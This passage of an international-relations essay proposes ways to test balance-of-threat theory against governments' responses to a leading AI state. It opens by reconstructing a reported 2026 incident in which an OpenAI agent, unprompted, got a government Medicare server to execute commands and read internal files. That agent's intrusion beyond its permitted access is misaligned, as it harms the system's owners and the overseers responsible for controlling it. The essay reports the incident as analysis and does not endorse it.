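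Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that ministers later released. The agent had made the server carry out instructions sent through its public interface, without a password. It read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August but did not notify the Australian agency until 10 September, when it emailed an address meant for tips from the public. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had read patient records.

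An analyst could easily treat this incident as evidence of hostile American intent. An American system had broken into a government server, and the company had known about it for at least four weeks before telling anyone in Canberra. At the press conference, a journalist asked whether a state actor might be behind the break-in.

But the evidence supports a much narrower conclusion. Albanese's opening statement criticised the agent's actions and the company's delay, and did not mention the American government. His deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the breach was accidental. In KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he says staff treated it as a technical matter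 and so contacted technical staff in Australia. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that the company notified more than 100 organisations, which makes it less likely that anyone had singled out Australia. But Kwon's testimony is OpenAI's own account, so it is relevant to perceived intent only if Australian officials believed it.

| Evidence | What it concerns | Use in scoring American intent |
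|---|---|---|
| Officials' emails and texts, September 2026 | The flaw, OpenAI's delays and who would announce the breach first | Strongest source, since officials wrote them before the public response |
| Albanese's statement, 24 September | The agent and OpenAI | Weak, because he was also announcing a taskforce and defending planned laws |
| Kwon's testimony, 6 October | OpenAI's own intentions | None by itself |
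| Poll on AI, August 2026 | Public attitudes to the technology | None, because it did not ask about the United States |

On these sources, coders should give OpenAI a 1, for a company that was careless but not trying to harm Australia. For the United States they should record "no evidence", unless the full set of messages mentions Washington. They should also consider the breach under offensive capabilities, since an AI agent got into a government server without being asked to. They should raise that rating only modestly, because the portal was an old system and Kwon said the breach was "not super sophisticated".

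Press accounts of the wider relationship differ. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), the breach added to tensions with American technology companies, and Washington had already criticised Australia's ban on social media for children under 16. But The Straits Times reports that the Australian government still wants American AI companies to invest in the country. Both accounts are plausible, but they are journalists' assessments and can't replace documents from the officials themselves.

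The timing of Australia's response can also mislead. The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI* cites a report that the government meant to introduce an AI safety bill by the end of 2026 and pass it early in 2027. Albanese had planned such legislation before he learned of the breach, although he said the incident would influence it. An analyst who treats the law as a response to the breach, and then quotes ministers' arguments for the law as proof that they felt threatened, is again reasoning in a circle.

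The score for the United States would rise to 3 if ministers had written, before the cut-off date, that they expected Washington to punish Australia for regulating American companies. A forecaster working in early October could not have checked the private messages, because the government did not release them until 23 November. She could revise the score after that, but would have to leave her original forecast on record.

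## Fixing in advance what counts as balancing

An analyst who scores perceived intent honestly can still protect balance-of-threat theory from a failed prediction by widening what counts as balancing. If she predicts that a government will balance and it signs no alliance, she can cite a critical speech, a delayed trade deal or a new rule on data instead. Most governments take a step like one of these every year.

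Suppose a researcher counts ten kinds of act as balancing, and each has a 20 per cent chance of happening in a given year for reasons unrelated to any threat. If the acts are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. If she counted only one kind of act, it would be 20 per cent. The length of the list matters as much as the weights on the elements of threat. Scholars have argued about it mainly in connection with the United States after 1991.

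### The coalition that did not form

The collapse of the Soviet Union left the United States without a rival of similar strength. T. V. Paul's *Soft Balancing in the Age of U.S. Primacy* (2005) reports that the United States accounted for more than 47 per cent of the world's military spending in 2004–05 and 60 per cent of spending on military research. Yet China, France, Germany, India and Russia did not raise their defence budgets significantly in response and formed no military alliance against the United States.

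Walt answered that the other major powers did not see the United States as a major threat. Brooks and Wohlforth (2005) write in *Hard Times for Soft Balancing* that Walt and like-minded scholars attributed the weak response to the United States' reputation for benign intentions and to a lead so large that a coalition against it would have been hard to assemble.

Of the two reasons, only the reputation fits easily with balance-of-threat theory. Aggregate power is one of the elements of threat, so a larger lead should produce more balancing. An analyst who keeps both reasons can use American power to explain either a coalition or the lack of one. A defender of Walt can reply that the size of the lead affects what states can do, not what they fear, and that he always made an exception for states without useful allies. That is fair, but a forecaster who relies on this reply has to say beforehand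 how large a lead makes resistance hopeless.

Walt did not predict before 1991 that no coalition would form against the United States. A careful reader of his 1985 article could have worked out that a distant and trusted superpower would meet little resistance, but Walt himself expected the balance between the superpowers to last. His essay on why no coalition had formed appeared in a 2002 book, after a decade without one.

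In 2004 he did predict that if American behaviour made others fear that the United States would use its power to harm them, "the number of potential 'soft balancers' will grow." But he gave no date or number, and whether the prediction proves correct depends on who counts as a soft balancer.

Another explanation of the missing coalition does not depend on America's reputation. In *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, Levy and Thompson (2010) compared coalitions within Europe with coalitions in the global maritime system over five centuries. States often combined against a dominant land power in Europe but much less often against the leading sea power. When power at sea became more concentrated, coalitions against the leader became fewer and smaller, and the leader had more and larger alliances on its side than against it. Levy and Thompson argue that sea powers care more about access to markets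 than about taking territory from other great powers.

This partly supports Walt, because a sea power is usually distant and has little interest in its rivals' land. But it implies that other states would have tolerated any leading sea power in 1991, even one with a worse reputation. A study of coalitions can also miss states that respond by arming themselves, as Germany did when it built a fleet against Britain. The United States is also an unusual sea power, since it kept a large army in Europe throughout the Cold War.

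The Iraq War made it possible to tell the two explanations apart, because in 2003 America's reputation suffered while its location stayed the same. If its reputation had been keeping the other powers from balancing, they should have begun to balance.

### Pape's and Paul's case

Robert Pape and T. V. Paul thought that other states had balanced against the United States through soft balancing, which means opposing a strong state by diplomatic, economic or institutional means. Hard balancing uses arms and military alliances. In *Soft Balancing against the United States* (2005), Pape argued that the major powers were already using soft balancing to delay, frustrate and undermine American policies. He warned that it could become the basis for hard balancing if Washington continued its aggressive unilateral military policies. His warning never had a clear test, because the United States launched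 no invasion comparable to that of Iraq in 2003 in the decade that followed.

Paul explains why states would choose the softer method. The major powers did not fear conquest by the United States, partly because several of them had nuclear weapons and partly because Washington did not give material support to separatists in China, India or Russia. They did worry about the United States' readiness to attack other countries without United Nations approval. He expects soft balancing when three conditions hold: the leader's behaviour is worrying but does not endanger the major powers' sovereignty, the leader supplies security and economic benefits that others can't easily replace, and the leader can't easily retaliate.

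One of his cases is NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999 over its treatment of Albanians in Kosovo. Russia and China prevented the Security Council from authorising the campaign, then proposed a resolution to halt it, which lost by twelve votes to three. Russia also suspended its cooperation with NATO and held military exercises with neighbouring states. Its prime minister proposed a "strategic triangle" with China and India, but the alliance never formed.

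Paul's other case is the invasion of Iraq. France, Germany and Russia threatened to stop any resolution authorising force. NATO members that opposed the war twice blocked plans to help defend Turkey before giving way. These countries did not prevent the invasion, but Paul argues that they deprived it of legitimacy and made it harder for the United States to find peacekeepers.

Soft balancing is a serious attempt to update the theory. *Soft balancing, institutions and peaceful change*, a later restatement, argues that economic interdependence and international institutions have made alliances and arms races less attractive. If one method becomes less attractive, we would expect governments to use another more, and a researcher who counts only alliances will miss the change. The concept is still in use. *Understanding change in times of crises* (He, Wivel and colleagues, 2026) includes it among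 the non-military strategies that states increasingly prefer.

But Paul counts so much as balancing that it is hard to see what he would exclude. He lists bandwagoning and leaving the balancing to others among the ways major powers were constraining the United States and protecting their own influence. He also suggests that if the leader moderates its behaviour in response to soft balancing, we can infer that it partly succeeded. A leader may moderate its behaviour for many other reasons, including a war that is going badly.

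### The ordinary explanations

In *Waiting for Balancing* (2005), Keir Lieber and Gerard Alexander objected that soft balancing is hard to define and looks the same as normal diplomatic friction. France left NATO's military command in 1966, during the Cold War, and nobody concluded that it had joined the Soviet side. They also argued that American policy after the attacks of September 2001 threatened very few states, so most had no reason to balance. This is consistent with Walt's theory, but supports it only if there is separate evidence of how threatened those states felt.

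Brooks and Wohlforth made a more detailed case, identifying four ordinary reasons for obstructing the United States: economic gain, security problems closer to home, honest disagreement about a policy, and domestic politics. They then examined the main examples that supporters of soft balancing had cited.

Russia's defence industry needed foreign customers whatever the United States did, though its arms sales to China and India looked like an effort to shift military power away from the United States. In 2001 only 10 per cent of Russian defence firms received orders from their own government, and the industry was producing less than a third of its 1992 output. Brooks and Wohlforth suggest that Russia would have been just as eager to sell if the United States had cut its military spending by two thirds. They give a similar explanation for Russia's nuclear work in Iran, where one reactor was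 worth up to $1 billion and kept a struggling industry in business.

In their view, European plans for a joint force of 60,000 soldiers came from a fear that the United States would do less in Europe. The force was meant for crises like those in the Balkans, so it would have complemented American forces instead of competing with them. A weaker or more distant United States would have given the Europeans more reason to build it.

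Opposition to the Iraq War had different causes in each country. Gerhard Schröder, the German chancellor, was losing an election campaign and needed to win back left-wing voters. In Turkey, the government asked parliament to let American troops invade from Turkish soil. More members voted for the proposal than against it, but because of 19 abstentions it fell three votes short of the required majority. That result is hard to interpret as a considered strategy against American power.

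France is the strongest case for soft balancing, because its leaders said they wanted a multipolar world. Yet France had prepared to contribute perhaps 15,000 troops to the Iraq war if the Security Council approved it. It also urged Washington not to seek a second resolution, offering to voice its disapproval but otherwise stand aside. A state that saw American power as the danger would not have offered to make the invasion easier. Brooks and Wohlforth conclude that France was bargaining to protect the value of its veto and to influence American decisions.

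Their treatment of French speeches is also a useful warning. When President Jacques Chirac announced that he would veto the resolution, the press widely quoted him as saying "We want to live in a multipolar world," but the rest of the sentence was about harmonious relations and the United Nations. Leaders have many reasons to talk about balance. In Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), Daniel Nexon notes that such talk helps them justify their policies, and he thinks scholars have mistakenly grouped several different things under the name "soft balancing".

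Brooks and Wohlforth are persuasive about most of these cases, but their conclusion that soft balancing played "no discernable role" in any of them is stronger than their evidence. They acknowledge that inside information was scarce and that the French, Russian and Chinese governments were not very open about how they made decisions. *Soft Balancing in the Americas*, by Friedman and Long, avoids some of this difficulty by studying Latin American resistance to the United States in an earlier period, for which they could use private diplomatic records.

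Applying their test to Walt's theory also raises a problem. They count an act as balancing only if it responds to the concentration of power in the United States after 1991. They concede that China bought Russian weapons partly because of American military support for Taiwan, but set this aside because China had wanted a stronger position over Taiwan since 1949. Balance-of-threat theory doesn't require the threat to be new or to come from a single dominant power. If China bought the weapons because it feared American intervention, it was balancing, even if Russia sold them only for the money.

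### A rule for counting

The dispute suggests a stricter definition. An act counts as balancing only if it meets all three of these conditions:

- It is costly. The government gives up money, trade or goodwill that it could have kept.
- It targets the leader's ability to coerce. If the act works, the leader has less to threaten the government with.
- The government would not have done it without the perceived threat.

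This rule adapts the standards of Brooks and Wohlforth, who ask what a government will sacrifice and whether it would have acted if the United States had been weaker. It refers to perceived threat instead of power alone, to fit Walt's theory.

The veto threats over Kosovo and Iraq mostly fail the cost requirement, and Paul himself calls such strategies "low-cost". The European force does not count as balancing because it did not reduce America's ability to coerce anyone. Turkey's refusal was costly, since the government lost the economic package it had been negotiating with Washington, but it does not count either, because it was not caused by fear of the United States.

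Acts that fail the rule can be hedging, bandwagoning or ordinary policy. Hedging here means taking low-cost precautions against a state while continuing to work with it, so it meets every condition except cost. Bandwagoning, as before, means siding with the threatening state. An act is ordinary policy if the government would have done the same thing without any threat.

Suppose a government can rent computing power from the leader's firms for $1 billion a year or provide its own for $1.6 billion. The cost of independence is the $600 million difference. If the forecaster has decided that an act is costly when its cost exceeds 1 per cent of the defence budget, and that threshold is $400 million for this country, then the government's choice to provide its own computing power counts as costly.

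If the domestic programme also brings jobs and skills that the government values at $100 million, the government is paying a net $500 million for protection against the leader, and the programme is balancing. If the jobs and skills are worth $500 million, the net cost is only $100 million. The government still would not have built the programme without the threat, but it is paying little for protection, so the programme is hedging. If they are worth $700 million, the government would have built the programme anyway, and it is industrial policy. The forecaster should estimate these benefits before the announcement, because ministers will want to exaggerate them afterwards.

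She can seldom observe what a government would have done without the threat, so she needs a comparison. Suppose six in ten governments that fear the leader build their own computing capacity, and so do five in ten similar governments that trust it. Fear then explains only about one in six of the fearful governments' programmes. Without the comparison, all six would have seemed to support the theory.

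A strict rule for what counts as balancing makes the test harder for Walt's theory when it predicts balancing, because fewer acts will qualify. But when the theory predicts that states will not balance against a trusted leader, the same rule makes the test easier, because mild resistance won't count against it. A researcher should therefore publish a second count that includes hedging, and choose before the events which count will decide whether the forecast was right.

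### Sorting responses to an AI leader

The same act can belong in any of the four categories, depending on its cost and purpose. In the table, the leader is a state that the government considers threatening. The last column includes ordinary regulation and procurement as well as industrial policy.

| Response | Balancing | Bandwagoning | Hedging | Ordinary policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic computing programme | The government pays heavily to keep services running if the leader cuts it off | It gives the leader's firms control of the programme to avoid punishment | It keeps a small reserve and rents the rest from the leader | It wants jobs and cheaper computing |
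| Pooled model development | Members give up money and control to escape the leader's pressure | They join the leader's project because they fear exclusion | They set up a small joint fund but keep their contracts with the leader | They want to share costs or serve their own languages |
| Export restrictions | The government loses sales to deny the leader chips, machinery or minerals | It restricts sales to the leader's rival because the leader threatens it | It creates a licensing system but rarely refuses a licence | It keeps materials at home to help local manufacturers |
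| Refusing the leader's models | It accepts much worse or dearer models to avoid dependence | Does not apply | It bans them from a few sensitive offices | It objects to their price, quality or privacy terms |
| Adopting the leader's models | Possible only against another state | It adopts them to appease the leader | It adopts them but pays for a backup supplier | They are the best value |
| Sabotage | It risks retaliation to slow or damage the leader's AI systems | It attacks the leader's rival under pressure from the leader | It gains access to the leader's systems but does no damage | It wants to help its own firms win customers |
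| Treaty proposal | It accepts costly limits on itself in order to restrain the leader | It signs the leader's draft to avoid punishment | It proposes talks while continuing to cooperate | It wants to prevent accidents or common crimes |

Domestic computing is likely to cause the most mistakes, because almost every government can find an economic reason for it. The forecaster also has to check where the chips come from. A data centre filled with the leader's chips protects a country against losing access to the leader's online services, but it offers less protection if the leader stops selling replacements, and would offer none if the leader could switch the chips off remotely.

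A government that buys the leader's models to defend itself against a hostile neighbour is balancing against that neighbour with the leader's help, as West European governments balanced against the Soviet Union with American help in the Cold War. The forecaster therefore has to name the state the government fears before classifying the purchase.

Kai He, a political scientist, distinguishes positive balancing, which strengthens the state itself (for example, through a computing programme), from negative balancing, which weakens its rival (for example, through an export restriction). He expects governments to choose positive balancing more often as the perceived threat grows, and negative balancing when it is lower. A forecaster can therefore test which kind of balancing a government chooses, as well as whether it responds at all. Sabotage would be hard to reconcile with this prediction, because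 it is negative balancing but a government would probably risk it only under a serious threat.

Companies' decisions are also hard to classify. He and colleagues suggest that AI may give corporations more influence in world politics. If a bank stops using the leader's models because its insurer objects, that should count as balancing only if the government ordered or paid for the decision, because otherwise it is not a state's response.

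A treaty can restrict a strong state's ability to coerce others. In 1933, after American forces had occupied Haiti, Nicaragua and the Dominican Republic, the American republics signed a convention declaring that no state had the right to intervene in another's affairs. An AI treaty could serve a similar purpose if it prevented the leader from cutting off hospitals or power companies during a dispute. But a government can propose a treaty without giving anything up, so the forecaster should normally count a treaty as balancing only once a government gives up something for it, such as the right to build a powerful model of its own or to keep inspectors out of its data centres.

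## Writing testable predictions about responses to an AI leader

Once a forecaster has scored perceived intent and fixed a rule for what counts as balancing, she can write predictions that could fail. Each needs a condition, a response that others can measure, a deadline and a result that would count against the theory. She also has to work out what rival theories predict in the same situation.

### How a lead might look from abroad

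The boldest forecast about an AI leader comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which argues that rivals would answer any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. This could range from covert operations that spoil the training of a model to physical attacks on data centres. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

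In their account, the danger comes from the capability itself. A leader that built a superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, would put its rivals' survival at risk whether or not it kept control of it. A well-meaning leader is therefore little safer than a hostile one, which is close to Waltz's view of power. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) makes a slightly different claim, that states would threaten projects they perceived as imminent threats to their survival. That wording leaves some room for perceived intent, so a forecaster has to say which version she is testing.

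The claim is also hard to test because it describes a deterrent. If there is no sabotage, the rivals may have been unconcerned, or the leader may have held back because it feared they would sabotage it. The clearest evidence against the claim would be a leader that openly bid for dominance and was not sabotaged.

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that states could carry out the threat. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, and that they would have no obvious threshold for deciding when to attack. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many uneven steps, and says that most reports on Chinese official thinking describe a gradual competition in which no moment of defeat is approaching. He accepts that this could change if leaders came to believe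 that a single breakthrough would decide the contest.

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree about how governments would interpret a lead in artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or outperforms people across a broad range of tasks. RAND, an American research organisation, published the collection with the University of Pennsylvania. In one chapter, Karl Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about a lead matter more for stability than the lead itself. Chinese leaders might see an American lead as a threat to their state's survival. But they might also be content to let American firms do the pioneering work, expecting China to copy it and apply it better, or they might doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

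James Fearon's chapter gives nuclear-armed states another reason to stay calm. He argues that AGI is unlikely to make anyone confident of destroying a well-prepared nuclear force in a first strike, because the defender can use submarines, mobile launchers and decoys, and the attacker can never rehearse the actual attack. The leader would therefore gain only limited power to coerce a state with such a force. Miles Brundage warns in the same collection that a government might still strike first if it believed a rival was about to neutralise its deterrent. Fearon's argument would not prevent this if the government had not accepted it.

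These beliefs would produce different responses to the same lead. A government that planned to copy the leader's research would have little reason to sabotage the laboratories doing it, though it would probably spy on them. The absence of sabotage would therefore not show that it trusted the leader. More spending on AI would also be weak evidence of balancing. In a RAND model, incentives favour faster development until states find ways to coordinate, so a trailing state might well have spent the money anyway.

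The leader could also be the attacker. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) consider preventive war unlikely, but think a state would be more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. Balance-of-threat theory gives little basis for predicting what a threatening power will do to protect its position.

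### Whether restraint could reassure anyone

If perceived intent matters, a leader should be able to reduce opposition without giving up its lead. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might do this. It begins with the fear that powerful AI would give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the country could get its way indefinitely in every area of power. The United States could then threaten another country's survival, which Patell and Guest call trampling.

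They don't claim that such an advantage is possible. A government that believed in it might still attack early, and might even accept a risk of nuclear war, because it feared losing its independence otherwise. But it would have to believe that the advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get it, and that the United States would use it to trample others. Suppose a government puts the chance of each at 50 per cent, assuming the earlier ones are true. Its estimate of the chance of being trampled is then 12.5 per cent. If American restraint reduced the third estimate to 20 per cent, the total would fall to 5 per cent. A government that would attack at 10 per cent would then change its mind, even though American capability had not changed.

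Patell and Guest use this point against Hendrycks and Khoja, who write that states cannot trust rivals not to use superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest think this overlooks that a leader could deliberately build trust. The leader also wouldn't need to reassure its rivals forever if they expected to catch up.

The predictions focus on the government even though companies build the models, partly because foreign officials may not distinguish between the two. After AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat the best human Go players, Chinese military researchers repeatedly linked the company's abilities to American state power.

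#### Which promises would be believable

Patell and Guest adapt a standard model of signalling between states. The leader is either restrained or aggressive, and only the leader knows which. The leader sends a signal, and the rival then decides whether to start a preventive war. If there is no war, the leader gains its advantage and decides whether to exploit it. Exploiting the advantage is worth *V* to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one.

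The leader can tie its hands by making a promise that carries a penalty of *m* if broken, for example lost reputation. An aggressive leader keeps the promise only if *m* is at least as large as *V*. If *V* is 30 and *m* is 5, an aggressive leader still gains 25 by breaking the promise, so making it does not reassure others.

A sunk cost, which the leader pays at once whatever it does later, works even less well. If an aggressive leader has already paid 5, it ends with 25 if it exploits its advantage and −5 if it does not. Exploiting the advantage still leaves it 30 better off, however much it has paid. An aggressive leader would therefore pay to look restrained, wait until it was strong enough, and then attack. Costs paid in later instalments fail for the same reason. Patell and Guest have more hope for costs that the leader pays in advance and recovers only if it shows restraint.

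In the model, if the penalty for breaking a promise is large enough, both restrained and aggressive leaders make the promise and keep it. The rival therefore learns nothing about what the leader wants, but is reassured because the penalty outweighs any gain from exploitation. Coders measuring perceived intent should therefore record what officials expect the leader to do, since their guesses about what it wants to do may not change.

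#### The proposed commitments

Several of the measures could start soon. The United States could hold regular talks with its adversaries and appoint officials with a record of restraint. It could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how AI models should behave, with audits and a public process for changing them. Congress could also get more oversight of secret weapons programmes, covert action and decisions to use force.

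The wording would matter. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict partly as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but a first strike by AI-enabled weapons might involve no soldiers and end much sooner.

Patell and Guest describe three other ideas as speculative. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country that would let it use them remotely but could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked someone. It could build weapons that fire only in response to aggression. It could also arrange for some of its key assets to lock or degrade automatically if monitors detected an American first strike. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a loosely similar mechanism, in which United Nations sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended.

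#### The difficulties they admit

A penalty that looks large today may look small to a country that AI has made far richer, and a country that no longer needs other states' cooperation may care less about its reputation. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. They also describe a type shift problem, in which the leader's aims change. New officials may replace those who made the promise, or the same officials may become more aggressive as dominance becomes achievable.

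Technical guarantees would avoid some of this, but rivals would find them hard to check. Rivals would have to confirm that the models they know about cannot or will not help with an attack, and that no secret models exist. Even a model that refuses to help with an attack might help build a successor that does not refuse.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose chips with an extra processor that could prove how their owners had used them. If two blocs of countries distrusted each other, each could build one of two such processors for the same chip, which would lock unless the two processors agreed. Inspectors would also test a random sample of finished chips. If they tested one in every 1,000 chips and a cheat had altered 1,000, they would have about a 63 per cent chance of testing at least one altered chip. Aarne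 and Petrie therefore add other safeguards, such as supervising the factories and tracking the chips.

Some signals could backfire. If the United States announced new rules for secret AI weapons, other governments might conclude that such weapons were coming.

Patell and Guest conclude that restraint would be hard to make credible if adversaries were sure that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage and that it wanted to trample them. They are more hopeful if adversaries are uncertain, which they consider more realistic. Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, is more doubtful because reputations change slowly and foreign audiences can nearly always find something that confirms their suspicions.

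Some of these measures could not be used to test Walt's theory. If the leader removed dangerous capabilities from its models, or put its chips where another state could destroy them, it would become weaker as well as less frightening, so a balance-of-power theorist would also expect less balancing. Legal limits on a first strike are better because they could change what other governments expect without making the models less capable.

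### Five predictions

The thresholds below are a matter of judgment, and another forecaster could choose different ones, provided that she published them in advance with a list of the governments she would study. Intent scores run from 0 (means to help) to 4 (means to attack or overthrow), and balancing has the strict meaning defined earlier. All the predictions except the one about weak states exclude governments that are too weak to resist and have no available allies.

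1. Costly restraint reduces balancing. The condition is that the leader accepts a limit that would be expensive to reverse, its best models keep improving, and within six months coders find that its intent score has fallen by at least one point in ten or more governments. Over the next two years, those governments should begin at least a quarter fewer acts of balancing than in the two years before. A smaller fall, no fall or a rise would count against the theory.
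2. Threats to cut off access increase balancing. The condition is that the leader threatens to withhold chips or models from some partners unless they change a policy, while the capability gap between it and them stays about the same. Within 18 months, the share of threatened partners that begin balancing should be at least 15 percentage points higher than among similar partners that it did not threaten. A smaller difference would count against the theory.
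3. More suspicious governments balance more. On a single date, the forecaster pairs governments that have similar power, regimes, distance from the leader and dependence on its technology, but whose intent scores for the leader differ by at least two points. She then takes 15 pairs in which only one government balances during the next two years. It should be the more suspicious one in at least 11 of them, and ten or fewer would count against the theory.
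4. Weak states without available allies bandwagon. The condition is that a government scores the leader at 3 or 4, has less than 1 per cent of its computing power, and has no offer of technology or protection from another power. Within a year of a demand from the leader, more than half of such governments should make a costly concession that they had previously refused. If half or more hold out, that would count against the theory.
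5. A large lead does not provoke sabotage by governments that trust the leader. The condition is that the leader trains a model with at least ten times as much computing power as anyone else has used. In the following year, no government that is capable of sabotage and scores the leader at 0 or 1 should try to damage its AI systems. Even one well-documented attempt would count heavily against the theory.

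The first prediction needs a weight for intent relative to power, because the leader's power rises while its perceived hostility falls. The forecaster assumes that a one-point fall in the intent score matters more than two years of progress in AI. If the prediction fails, she may have chosen the wrong weight, so she should also look at governments that face the same leader but whose intent scores did not change. The theory predicts that these governments will balance more than the reassured ones.

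If the leader accepts limits that require sacrifices and nobody's opinion of it improves, the first prediction's condition is not met. That result would be evidence against restraint as a policy and would support Mueller's doubts, but it would not count against Walt's theory. Without the six-month deadline, a forecaster could wait to see whether balancing continued and, if it did, claim that the restraint must have failed to improve anyone's opinion.

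For the prediction about access, the leader must not have carried out its threat. Losing its chips would weaken a partner and widen the capability gap, so a theory based on power could explain the response. The matched pairs avoid this problem because every government faces the same leader with the same models on any one date, so the leader's power cannot explain why one government balances and another does not. The forecaster should still pair nuclear-armed states with each other, because Fearon's argument implies that such states have less to fear.

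### What the rival theories expect

The earlier comparisons cover all the main rival theories except power transition theory, which the American political scientist A. F. K. Organski introduced in the 1950s. It holds that war is most likely when a challenger that dislikes the existing order catches up with the dominant state. The preprint *An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory* (2026) argues that the theory suits AI well because it traces power to a country's population, economy and political capacity, all of which AI may change.

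The table compares the predictions of rival theories with those of balance-of-threat theory. "Same" means that a rival theory predicts the same outcome, even if for a different reason. The entries are inferences from each theory's general claims, not forecasts that Waltz, Organski or Schweller made about AI.

| Prediction from threat | Balance-of-power theory | Power transition theory | Schweller's bandwagoning for profit | Liberal theories | Hendrycks and colleagues |
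|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly restraint reduces balancing | No fall, because the leader's power is growing | A fall only among challengers that become happier with the existing order | No change unless the rewards for joining the leader change | Same, if laws or treaties bind the leader | Rivals still sabotage a bid for dominance |
| Threats to cut off access increase it | No change, because the gap is the same | More only from dissatisfied states that are catching up | States join whichever side offers more | Same, because customers avoid an unreliable supplier | No change unless the leader also bids for dominance |
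| More suspicious governments balance more | No difference between equally powerful states | Same, if the suspicious states also dislike the existing order | Ambitious states pursue gains whatever they think of the leader | Little difference between similar regimes | No difference between rivals facing the same bid |
| Weak states without allies bandwagon | Same, because they have no other side to join | Same, because weak states usually accept the dominant state's order | Same, if joining pays | Depends on who gains at home | No prediction |
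| Governments that trust the leader do not sabotage it | More balancing, which might include sabotage | Same, because no challenger is close to catching up | Same, if siding with the leader pays | Same, if they share institutions or are democracies | Sabotage by any that are rivals |

Weak states are the least useful case for testing Walt's theory, because three of its five rivals also predict that they will give in. A forecaster would learn more by comparing them with equally weak governments that have another supplier, since Walt expects those to resist more often. To tell Walt's explanation from Schweller's, she could look at what came before the concession. If governments give way after threats that offer them no reward, Walt's explanation, fear, fits better. Schweller's fits better if they move towards the leader when it offers cheaper chips and threatens nobody.

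Threats to cut off access have a similar problem, because a liberal scholar would expect any sensible customer to look for a second supplier. Comparing a threat with an ordinary shortage can help separate the two explanations. Suppose a factory fire puts a tenth of one country's chip supply at risk, and a threat from the leader does the same to another country. If the two governments respond equally strongly, unreliable supply alone explains both responses. Walt's theory gains support only if the threatened government responds more strongly.

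Sabotage, the most dramatic response, may also fail to distinguish the theories. If Chinese officials scored American intent at 4 and China then sabotaged an American AI project, followers of Walt, of Waltz, and of Hendrycks and colleagues could all say they had expected it. Only sabotage by a government that trusted the leader, or a capable rival's failure to oppose an open bid for dominance, would distinguish the theories. The first may never happen, because a government that trusts the leader is seldom its rival.

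Power transition theory and *Superintelligence Strategy* disagree more sharply with each other than either does with Walt. If the United States were the dominant state and its AI were pulling further ahead, power transition theory predicts that the risk of war would fall, because no challenger would be close to parity. *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that the danger would be greatest then. A forecaster can test these predictions against each other without scoring anyone's intentions.

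### What a theory gains by risking failure

The theories' predictions differ most usefully when the AI leader shows restraint, and invented probabilities can show how much evidence one result would provide. A forecaster using a threat theory with fixed weights and thresholds gives a 0.7 probability that balancing will fall. A balance-of-power theorist gives it 0.2 rather than zero, because balancing might fall for another reason, such as a recession. A third forecaster uses a loose threat theory that can explain either result, so she gives it 0.5.

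If balancing falls, the evidence favours the specified theory over the power theory by 3.5 to 1 (0.7 to 0.2), but over the loose theory by only 1.4 to 1 (0.7 to 0.5). If balancing does not fall, the evidence favours both rivals over the specified theory. The probability of that result is 0.3 under the specified theory, 0.8 under the power theory and 0.5 under the loose theory, so the odds are about 2.7 to 1 for the power theory and 1.7 to 1 for the loose one.

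Someone who began by thinking the three theories equally likely would revise her view like this:

| | Before | After a fall | After no fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specified threat theory | 33% | 50% | 19% |
| Power theory | 33% | 14% | 50% |
| Loose threat theory | 33% | 36% | 31% |

The result can neither raise nor lower support for the loose theory by much. The specified theory can rise to 50 per cent only because it could also have fallen to 19. A forecaster's probabilities for the two results must add up to 1, so she can raise one only by lowering the other. If she raised her probability of a fall in balancing from 0.7 to 0.9, a fall would favour her theory over the loose one by 1.8 to 1 instead of 1.4 to 1. But if balancing did not fall, the result would support her theory only a fifth as much as the loose one, instead of three fifths as much.

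A figure of 0.5 is too generous to the loose theory, because someone who intends to explain any result afterwards has not really given a probability. The remedy is to ask her for one beforehand. If she answers 0.7, she has specified her theory, and the result can count against it as it can against any other theory.

It takes far more evidence to distinguish a specified theory from a loose one than from a power theory. If balancing fell in two independent cases, the evidence would favour the specified theory over the power theory by about 12 to 1. It would take seven such cases in a row to favour the specified theory over the loose one by 10 to 1. One failed prediction wouldn't rule out the specified theory. If balancing fell in four of five independent cases, the evidence would still favour it over the power theory by about 56 to 1 and over the loose theory by 2.3 to 1.

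### Few cases and a fast-moving leader

Seven independent cases of costly restraint by an AI leader may never exist. Governments also watch one another, so ten European states relaxing after the same American law would be closer to one case than to ten. The matched pairs provide more observations, but even they give a weak test. A theory that predicts three pairs in four correctly would get at least 11 out of 15 right only about 69 per cent of the time, while coin flips would do so about 6 per cent of the time.

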